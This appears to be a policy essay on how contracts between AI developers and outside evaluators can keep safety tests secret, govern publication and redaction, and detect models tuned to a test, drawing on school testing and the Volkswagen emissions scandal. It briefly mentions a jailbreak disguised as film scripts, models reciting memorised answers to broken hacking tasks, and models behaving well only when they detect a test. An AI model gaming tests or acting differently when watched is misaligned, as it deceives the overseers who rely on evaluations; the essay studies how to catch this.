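In much of this work, the evaluator examines the developer's own tests. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests, and METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, it asked outsiders to review how it had estimated the harm a criminal could do by training the model further. OpenAI explains that few organisations outside the big developers could have run such large experiments themselves.

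The developer already knows these tests, so the evaluator has no items to protect. The evaluator can still find that a test is too easy or that the data don't support the conclusion. To do this well, it needs to know how the developer used the test, including how many model versions the developer scored and whether it trained any of them on similar scenarios. The contract should give the evaluator a right to those records. The old transcripts that Transluce may read could supply part of this history.

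The developer and the outside tester may also each write part of a test. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests and the institute's experts devised the attack. The attack worked, and this was a real discovery because OpenAI hadn't prepared the model for it. A failed attack would have been weaker evidence that the safeguards were sound, because OpenAI could have checked beforehand that they covered every request on its list. A report on such a test should state who wrote the requests, who wrote the attacks and when the developer first saw each.

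### What the developer may see, and what it may do with it

The contract should include a list that assigns each part of the test a level of access. Everyone can see the design, the developer can also see the practice set, and only the evaluator can see the held-out and reserve sets. The list should also state what the developer receives after a run, including any transcripts.

The agreement should also include a sentence stating that the evaluator owns all items, answers and scoring materials, whenever it wrote them. In excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, OpenAI treats everything the evaluator produces in the work as OpenAI's confidential information. Under some of the contracts, OpenAI apparently owns this material and licenses it back for research. Items the evaluator already had are exempt from the confidentiality rule, but items it writes during the project may not be.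 Without the ownership sentence, the evaluator might need OpenAI's permission to use those newer items in paid tests of a competitor's model.

The excerpts contain nothing on whether OpenAI may read the evaluator's tests or train on them. They limit some confidentiality duties to two years, except for trade secrets. If that limit covers the evaluator's test items, a held-out set could lose confidentiality protection while still in use.

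For permitted uses, the choices run from "read only" to "train freely". The evaluator can allow everything for a practice set. For held-out items, a ban on training alone is too narrow, because a developer can fit its model to the test in other ways. A fuller clause might read:

> The developer may not use the held-out items, the model's replies to them, or anything derived from either, to train, select or adjust any model or safeguard.

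"Derived" covers scenarios that resemble the test items, and "select" covers choosing the model version with the best score. "Safeguard" covers the filters around the model, which a company can fit to a test just as easily. The clause needs one exception, so that the developer can fix problems the evaluator reports. For example, if the evaluator finds that a model complies with requests disguised as film scripts, the developer must be free to train against such requests. The contract can let the developer use the evaluator's written findings for any repair, but not the test items behind them.

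The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, contains a similar training ban. Under the final text of July 2025, signatories promise not to train on the inputs or outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' permission. But this promise appears in the part on monitoring models already on the market, so a contract for testing before release should repeat it.

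The evaluator can accept ordinary logging, ask for zero data retention or use a secure enclave. OpenAI offers zero retention "where needed", but the contract should specify who decides when it is needed. The contract should also list the systems covered, including safety filters, error reports and any laptops the developer lends, and fix these terms for the whole engagement. Otherwise the company can change them when a new model appears, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The developer has a legitimate interest in monitoring outsiders who use its unreleased models, and it can record who connected, when and for how long without storing the prompts.

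The contract should also state the number of attempts and define "attempt". OpenAI recommends that evaluators report "attempts/retries", but it means the number of tries a model gets at one task. Readers also need to know how many times the developer attempted the whole test.

### Time to repair, and a new test afterwards

OpenAI's principle that developers should get time to fix problems before publication is sensible. If an evaluator publishes a working jailbreak the day it finds one, criminals can use it before the developer has a fix. But an open-ended repair period would let the developer delay publication for as long as it kept working on the problem.

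The contract therefore needs a deadline. Security researchers who find a flaw in software often give its maker 90 days to fix it before publishing. An unreleased model endangers few people outside the company, so the repair period can end at release. If the company releases the model without fixing the fault, the evaluator should publish the finding the same day and hold back, until a fixed date, only the details that would help an attacker.

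The developer should also have to respond to each finding. After the gpt-oss review, OpenAI recorded which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. A contract can require the same within two weeks. Otherwise, an evaluator may not learn that the developer ignored its main warning until the model is released.

After a repair, the evaluator should test again on items the developer hasn't seen, so it needs access at two points at least. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors had received both early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for release. Such access makes a retest possible. The contract should also require the evaluator to draw the new items from its reserve and bar the developer from choosing them.

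The agreement should also list the changes that require a retest. New weights are an obvious case, but a developer can also weaken a model's protection by changing its standing instructions or loosening a filter. The parties could agree on a full retest for new weights and a 60-item retest for a filter change.

Apollo Research objects that tests just before release come too late to catch some dangers. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, and a model can do damage inside the company before any customer sees it. A contract can therefore schedule the first sealed test for the start of wide internal use. The evaluator will then need more held-out items, because it will test more versions of the model.

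### Who decides what the public learns

Developers' control over publication ranges from a veto to a right to comment. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts are near the strict end. They require evaluators to get written approval before publishing, and they treat everything an unreleased model produces as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews drafts to protect confidential information and check facts. Evaluators including METR and Apollo Research have published reports after such a review.

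Anthropic once had similar powers over METR. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but if it had vetoed a review, readers couldn't have known.

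Under the October arrangement, Anthropic gave up the veto. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how it builds its models. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they are justified. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic decides whether something falls into a category.

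The first large report shows how much redaction matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider power than the one described three weeks before. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

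METR also kept the freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. However, readers have to take much of the evidence for this criticism on trust.

OpenAI's November terms resemble this. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI receives the report in advance and may ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. If the removals significantly affect its conclusions, Transluce can say so publicly. It can't publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public may never hear about a fault in such a model unless a released model has it too. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI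 Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee if talks with OpenAI's staff and executives fail.

Mowshowitz quotes the corresponding terms for Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can report what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. An employee's warning may therefore appear in the report only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement.

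Cotra thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluator's work. This partly conflicts with keeping the test secret, because the most convincing evidence that a model gave way is often the transcript, which contains test items. Cotra concedes that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out its prompts. An evaluator with held-out items can publish transcripts once it has retired the items in them.

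Judging by these examples, a good publication clause gives the developer no veto. The developer has ten working days to correct errors and request redactions in listed categories, and a neutral person settles disputes over what belongs in a category. The contract should also say whether the evaluator may refuse a redaction request, because if it may not, the developer can in effect order redactions.

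If the draft report sent to the developer for review were full of examples, the developer would see the held-out test items weeks before any retest. The evaluator should therefore leave those items out of the developer's copy and give the full version to someone outside the company's training teams. OpenAI's board committee could receive reports of faults in the model, but it is poorly suited to holding secret test items because it is still part of the developer.

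### Leaks and equal terms

Evaluators can leak a test too. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March, thieves stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its servers and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally left open. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but calls both incidents near-misses.

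OpenAI's contract excerpts require the evaluator to take all reasonable steps to protect OpenAI's information. The evaluator should ask for the same duty in return. Whichever side discovers a leak should tell the other within two days. The evaluator should then retire the affected test items, and the side responsible for the leak should pay for new ones. If a result already relied on the leaked items, the evaluator should add a warning to it or repeat the test.

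The remaining clause keeps any developer from getting an unfair advantage over the others. If several companies take the same test, each should get the same practice set on the same day, the same number of attempts and the same amount of detail about its results. The evaluator should promise every developer these terms and tell all of them if it makes an exception. A company with little money may need more help to run the practice set, but it shouldn't get more practice items.

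Nobody can check that terms are equal if they are secret. Under OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts, the contract itself is confidential, so an evaluator might not be able to reveal that OpenAI had seen half of a test. Epoch AI similarly needed OpenAI's permission to mention the company's involvement in FrontierMath. Apollo Research now has the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, and its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as essential to the pilot. Every evaluator should ask for the same right and use it to publish what the developer saw and when.

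Money can also make terms unequal. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and promises that no payment depends on the result. Anthropic adds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they test. The contract should include both rules and a promise that the developer won't end the engagement because of a finding.

### What standards and governments require

An evaluator with little bargaining power can point to outside standards, such as AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce will use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions it had at OpenAI. If other evaluators do the same, readers can compare their reports to see which terms each developer accepts.

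The EU Code goes further for the companies that sign it. Its second draft already included external evaluation, as Bucknall and colleagues noted. In the final version, signatories agree to add independent external tests to their own for models that could pose large-scale risks. They can skip the external tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator in good time and found none. A company could too easily qualify for the second exemption by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept, so evaluators who turn down a contract should record why.

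The main US text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. Anthropic, which signed it, says the companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz says OpenAI presents its November pilots as meeting its commitments under the Accord. Koch (2026) objects in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's recent firings show the risk of leaving enforcement to the companies.

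A company could keep a pledge that broad by signing almost any contract with an evaluator, including one that lets it train on every test the evaluator brings. Evaluators therefore have reason to prepare their own draft. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. That proposal would be a good place for a rule on test secrecy.

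### A timeline from practice set to published report

The timeline below is an example with invented results. It uses the misuse test, which has 60 practice attempts, 300 held-out attempts and 100 in reserve. Different writers wrote another 100 attempts using other languages and methods. The evaluator wants to establish that the model resists more than 90% of attacks. If the developer can take the test three times and the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of passing an inadequate model, the pass mark is 282 out of 300.

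| Weeks before release | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 | Both sides sign. The evaluator publishes the design, the pass mark and a digital fingerprint of the sealed items, and hands over the practice set. The developer may train on it. |
| 10 to 6 | The developer fixes its setup, tries out repairs and reruns the practice set as often as it likes. |
| 6 | The developer submits version A, which resists 271 of the 300 held-out attempts. The evaluator tells it only that the model failed. It then releases 60 of the 300 attempts, chosen at random, with transcripts, and replaces them from the reserve. |
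| 6 to 3 | The developer repairs the model and answers in writing every weakness that the transcripts reveal. |
| 3 | Version B resists 287 attempts and passes. The evaluator runs the 100 attempts by other writers once, and the model resists 91. |
| 2 to 0 | The developer reads a draft report without the sealed items. It has ten working days to correct errors and request redactions. |
| 0 | The company releases version B, and the evaluator publishes the report the same day. |

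The random choice in week 6 keeps the second score from being inflated. The developer would rather have all 29 attempts that beat version A, since those show what it needs to repair. But if the evaluator released exactly those and replaced them with new ones, version A would already resist the remaining 271 and would score about 297 out of 300 on the next run without any repair. A random 60 will include only about six failures, so the developer will have less to work with.

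The report should give both scores and the number of attempts. It should also give the 91 out of 100 separately and state that 100 attempts are too few to tell whether the model is weaker against unfamiliar attacks. After the developer has read the exact scores, the evaluator should replace part of the held-out set before testing the developer's next model.

If version B had also failed, the developer would have had one attempt left and no time to use it. The contract should specify in advance what happens in that case. The developer could postpone the release, or release on schedule and let the evaluator publish both failures that day.

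The evaluator needs the model for only a few days in week 6 and again in week 3, so the plan doesn't require employee-like access. But the parties must sign the agreement ten weeks before release, when the developer may not yet have a finished model to submit.

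## Checking whether a model was tuned to the test

A contract can forbid a developer from training on the held-out items, but someone still has to detect violations, whether deliberate or accidental. Evaluators can check in several ways, but the easiest methods detect the least.

### Searching the training data

The simplest check is to look for the test items in the training data. A program cuts each item into overlapping runs of, say, ten words and flags the item if any run appears in the data.

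*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) explains why searching the training data for a test's exact wording works poorly. The search misses translations, summaries and paraphrases, and it flags harmless matches, such as the alphabet written out as a list. It also can't detect whether a developer ran ten versions of the model on the test and kept the best, because doing so puts no test items in the training data.

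Checking is harder when the test is secret, because someone needs both the test items and the training data to compare them. The evaluator could turn each ten-word run in the test into a digital fingerprint and send the developer only the fingerprints. The developer would fingerprint its own data the same way and report the matches, so it would learn the wording only of passages it already had. The evaluator would still have to trust the developer to search all of its data. Even an honest developer may struggle to do that, because training has several stages and, as Zhang and colleagues note, developers may not keep good records of what went into each.

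Developers have seldom published the results of such searches. Zhang and colleagues looked at the leading models of 30 developers in 2024 and found adequate information for only nine. Four of the nine had released their training data, and five had published figures and a method. Three of the nine provided the information only after the researchers contacted them. The standard was also lenient, since the researchers didn't judge the quality of the methods. Anthropic had published no analysis for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Google had given too little detail for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

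Nobody seems to have repeated the count, and all of those models are now old. Developers have since disclosed some individual cases. Anthropic corrected its statement about the ARC puzzles, and OpenAI published evidence that GPT-5.2 had memorised a SWE-bench repair. In May 2026 OpenAI recommended that evaluation reports explain how the evaluators checked for contamination and how any confirmed cases changed the scoring. This advice is for outside evaluators and doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing overlap figures for every test it reports.

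### Looking for traces in the model

An evaluator who can't see the training data can test the model for canary strings, the markers that SecureBio puts into its items. If a model can complete a long random marker from its first few characters, the marker was in its training data. But someone who copies a single question into a forum will probably leave out the marker, and a dishonest developer can delete it. A model might also have picked up the marker from an article about the test without being trained on any items.

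Memorisation probes look for the items themselves. Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds:

- The evaluator gives the model the name of the test and the beginning of an item, and sees whether it can supply the rest.
- The evaluator looks at the probability the model gives to each word. An unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model finds very unlikely, and a memorised text contains fewer.
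- The evaluator compares different orders of the items. A model that never saw the test file has no reason to prefer the original order. If it gives that order a higher probability than any of 99 random ones, the chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 100.

The last two probes require the model's word probabilities, which many evaluators don't get. A model that recites a held-out item has almost certainly seen it, but all three probes can miss an item that appeared only once or twice in the training data, and a developer can train its model not to recite what it has memorised. Probes can also leak the test, because the evaluator has to type in part of an item. The evaluator should run them under the same protection as the test, or wait until it has retired the items.

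Broken tasks can also serve as probes. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Transluce that Claude 3.5 "solved" broken hacking tasks by giving memorised answers. Skill could not have produced those answers, so an evaluator that finds an unsolvable task in its test might do well to keep it there, unscored.

### Comparing practice and held-out scores

If a developer has tuned its model to the practice set, the model should do better there than on the held-out set. A gap can appear when the developer trained on copied or paraphrased test items, or picked the version with the best practice score. If the contract allowed training on the practice set, a gap means that the practice score overstates how well the model does, but it isn't evidence of misconduct.

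Suppose a model fails on 2% of practice items and 5% of held-out items. With n independent items in each set, the variances of the two rates add up, so the standard error of the gap is

√((0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95)/n)

By the usual 5% standard, a gap is significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of meeting that standard (a power of 80%), the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting the gap of 0.03 equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

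n = 2.8² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95)/0.03² ≈ 585

The evaluator therefore needs about 585 items in each set, or about 2,200 if it wrote them from templates with 15 wordings each and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.2.

A misuse test with 60 practice attempts and 300 held-out ones is far too small to reliably detect a 3-point gap in failure rates. The model would fail about one practice attempt and 15 held-out ones. Even if it failed no practice attempts, all 15 failures would fall in the held-out set by chance about 6% of the time. With only 60 practice attempts, an evaluator would miss the gap more often than not, however many held-out attempts were added.

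Larger gaps are much easier to detect. If the model fails on 2% of practice items and 20% of held-out ones, about 44 items in each set are enough to detect the difference. Small tests can therefore reveal crude memorisation but not mild tuning. AILuminate has 12,000 prompts in each set, so it could detect a gap of less than a percentage point if its prompts were independent.

Even a significant gap proves little by itself, because the held-out items may simply be harder. The evaluator needs to run both sets on a comparison model that never saw the practice set:

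| Model | Fails on practice items | Fails on held-out items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 2% | 5% | 3 points |
| Comparison model | 4% | 5% | 1 point |

The comparison model also does 1 point worse on the held-out items, so only two of the three points are evidence of tuning. Confirming those two points takes far more items, because all four failure rates are now uncertain and the difference to detect is smaller. If the two models' failures are unrelated, the same calculation gives about 3,000 items in each set. The evaluator needs fewer if both models tend to fail on the same items, or if it uses several comparison models.

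The comparison model should be about as capable as the model under test. An old model that fails on 40% of each set may do so for reasons that don't apply to a model that fails on 5%.

The absence of a gap doesn't show that the model wasn't tuned to the test either. The held-out items may have leaked too, which would raise both scores. A more likely problem is that the developer trained the model on the whole type of task. Suppose a model at first complies with 20% of misuse attempts in both sets. The developer generates 10,000 attempts in the same style and trains on them, and the rate falls to 2% in both sets. The gap is zero before and after, yet the model may still comply with 20% of attacks in a different style. Anthropic's lookalike scenarios had roughly this effect.

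### Writing a second test

If a held-out set has leaked or is ageing, an evaluator can write a new test after the developer has submitted its final model. Zhang and colleagues give an example from programming contests. OpenAI had reported excellent results for GPT-4 on contest problems and said there was no contamination. Others then found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of a set of more recent ones. GSM1k allows the same kind of comparison for school arithmetic and controls more carefully for difficulty.

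The method comes from research on schools. In the 1980s, American states and districts reported fast-rising scores on tests that had consequences for schools. Koretz, Linn and colleagues gave pupils in one large district an unfamiliar test of the same content, with nothing at stake (*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, 1991). The pupils appeared to know much less than their usual scores suggested.

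The best-known case is Texas, where pupils had to pass the state's test to finish high school, and the results affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Teachers gave the test to their own classes. The state published the questions each year, and the next year's were very similar. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the state's results with those of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test with no consequences for teachers or pupils.

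Between 1994 and 1998, Texan fourth graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group. On the national NAEP test they rose by only 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for the others, and scores were rising in the rest of the country too. The state test also showed black and Hispanic pupils catching up with white pupils, but the NAEP showed no such trend. Teaching to the test had inflated the state scores and misled people about who was improving and by how much.

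Pupils did improve on the NAEP, so at least part of the gain was real. The rest may not all be inflation, because the two tests don't cover exactly the same material. Klein and colleagues quote a warning by Robert Linn, one of the researchers in the 1991 study, that diverging results don't prove that the NAEP is right. A gap alone also doesn't show what caused it. Phelps, in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, asks whether high stakes alone explain such gains, or whether lax security and cheating by teachers also play a part. An AI evaluator who finds a gap has the same trouble telling deliberate training on the test from a leak.

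But the pattern is common. *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* (Neal, 2013) reports that many studies found scores rising on the test that counted but rising much more slowly or not at all on other tests of the same subject. The newest figures suggest a smaller effect than in Texas. *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) found that state scores outpaced the NAEP by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years between 2009 and 2024. At that rate, the gap after four years would be 0.1 standard deviations, compared with roughly 0.2 to 0.3 for reading in Texas.

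Reardon and colleagues also found that the NAEP is unreliable for measuring change over short periods, since about half of the variation between states in its two-year trends is noise. It tests only about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade. A safety evaluator who checks a 300-item test against a new 50-item test will have the same problem with noise.

Neal attributes the inflation to the way test makers keep scores comparable from year to year. They repeat some questions, often a fifth or more, and keep the format uniform, which helps teachers coach pupils for the test. If they wrote an entirely new test every year, they couldn't tell whether a change in scores came from the pupils or the test. AI evaluators have an advantage because they can give both tests to an old model, which doesn't learn anything in between.

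A new test helps only if it differs from the old one in the right ways. According to a 2008 piece in Education Week, score inflation depends on something about the test being predictable, whether content, format, style or scoring, and scores can be inflated even on a test that matches the curriculum perfectly. The people writing the new test should therefore vary everything that doesn't affect what it measures, even the length of the requests.

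### Watching what happens after release

The checks described so far all take place in tests, so a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well in all of them. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports that, according to the official notice to the company, the signals this software monitored precisely matched the federal test procedure. A second laboratory test that followed the same procedure would have missed the cheating.

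Driving the cars on ordinary roads exposed the problem. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports on three diesel cars fitted with portable instruments and driven on motorways, in cities and in the mountains. Two of the cars met the American limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that both were Volkswagens.

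The third car, a BMW, served much the same purpose as a comparison model. It stayed at or below the limit on most routes, so high emissions weren't inevitable in ordinary driving. But it emitted about ten times the limit on mountain roads, so the terrain may have caused some of the Volkswagens' excess emissions there. Their excess in cities is harder to excuse.

Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone and warned against generalising from three cars. Regulators took another 16 months to establish the cause. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's air regulator investigated and demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen then admitted that its cars had the software. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars with such software were sold in the US.

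American regulators responded by making their tests less predictable. In *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, a letter to manufacturers, Bunker (2015) announced extra tests under any conditions that drivers might reasonably meet in normal use. Good Morning America's *EPA expands emissions testing procedures amid VW scandal* quotes an EPA official: "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are."

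Diesel cars that met the European Union's limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre in the laboratory emitted 700 to 800 on average in real driving, according to the European Commission's *Clean Mobility*. The EU has therefore required new models to pass a road test as well since September 2017. The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) reports that the Commission's scientists later tested about 90 cars approved under the new rules, and all of them met the road limits.

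Those limits were looser than the laboratory limit, at first by a factor of 2.1. The rules also define which temperatures, altitudes and driving styles count, so the results are weak evidence about emissions outside those ranges. Still, cars became much cleaner even though manufacturers knew the rules. A manufacturer can't easily write software for one particular test when the route, traffic and weather change every time. This is encouraging evidence that AI evaluators can publish a test's design as long as the items vary enough.

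The researchers didn't need Volkswagen's permission to drive its cars. Similarly, after a model's release, an evaluator can test it through an ordinary customer account, so the developer can't tell the test from other traffic. The contract should explicitly allow this, since misuse attempts break most companies' terms of service and the developer may close the account. The evaluator can also ask the developer how often the model has cheated on real tasks. In a capability test, the warning sign would be a model that scored low on hacking before release but is good at it when customers use it.

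Evidence from real use comes too late to prevent the first harm. It is also incomplete, because criminals don't report their successes and nobody knows how many requests were attempts at misuse. For the most dangerous abilities, such as help with a biological weapon, no one should wait for such evidence.

### What to do when a check fails

An evaluator that finds a suspicious result should look for its own mistakes before it confronts the developer. It should check that the same scoring rule applied to both sets, that the items were equally hard for the comparison models, and that nobody on its own staff leaked them. If it finds no mistake that explains the result, it should ask the developer for a written explanation, along with records of the training data and of every version the developer scored.

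If test items turn up in the training data, the evaluator has to decide whether the model's score is still valid. Suppose a model resisted 287 of 300 held-out attempts, with a pass mark of 282, and a search then finds 12 of the attempts in the training data. If the model resisted all 12, removing them leaves 275 out of 288. The equivalent pass mark is 271, so the model still passes. But this correction is safe only if the 12 got into the data separately, for instance from a forum. If they came from a copy of the whole test, the search has probably missed paraphrases of the other 288, and the evaluator should retire the entire set.

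If the evidence is a gap between practice and held-out scores, the evaluator can keep the held-out score and ignore the practice score. If the model does well on both but badly on the second test or in real use, the evaluator should withdraw any claim that the model is safe beyond the kinds of cases it was tested on. In a capability test, the developer should apply the precautions for a dangerous model until a new test shows they are unnecessary.

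Different writers should produce the new test, and the evaluator should run it on a version of the model the developer can no longer change. The developer should postpone the release until the result is in. If the developer releases the model anyway, the evaluator should publish the original score together with the failed check and the developer's explanation.

The published account should describe the evidence without guessing at motives. It could report, for example, that the model failed 2% of practice items and 5% of held-out items, while a comparison model failed 4% and 5%. Readers can judge those figures for themselves. An accusation of cheating needs more evidence, such as the developer's own records or an admission like Volkswagen's.
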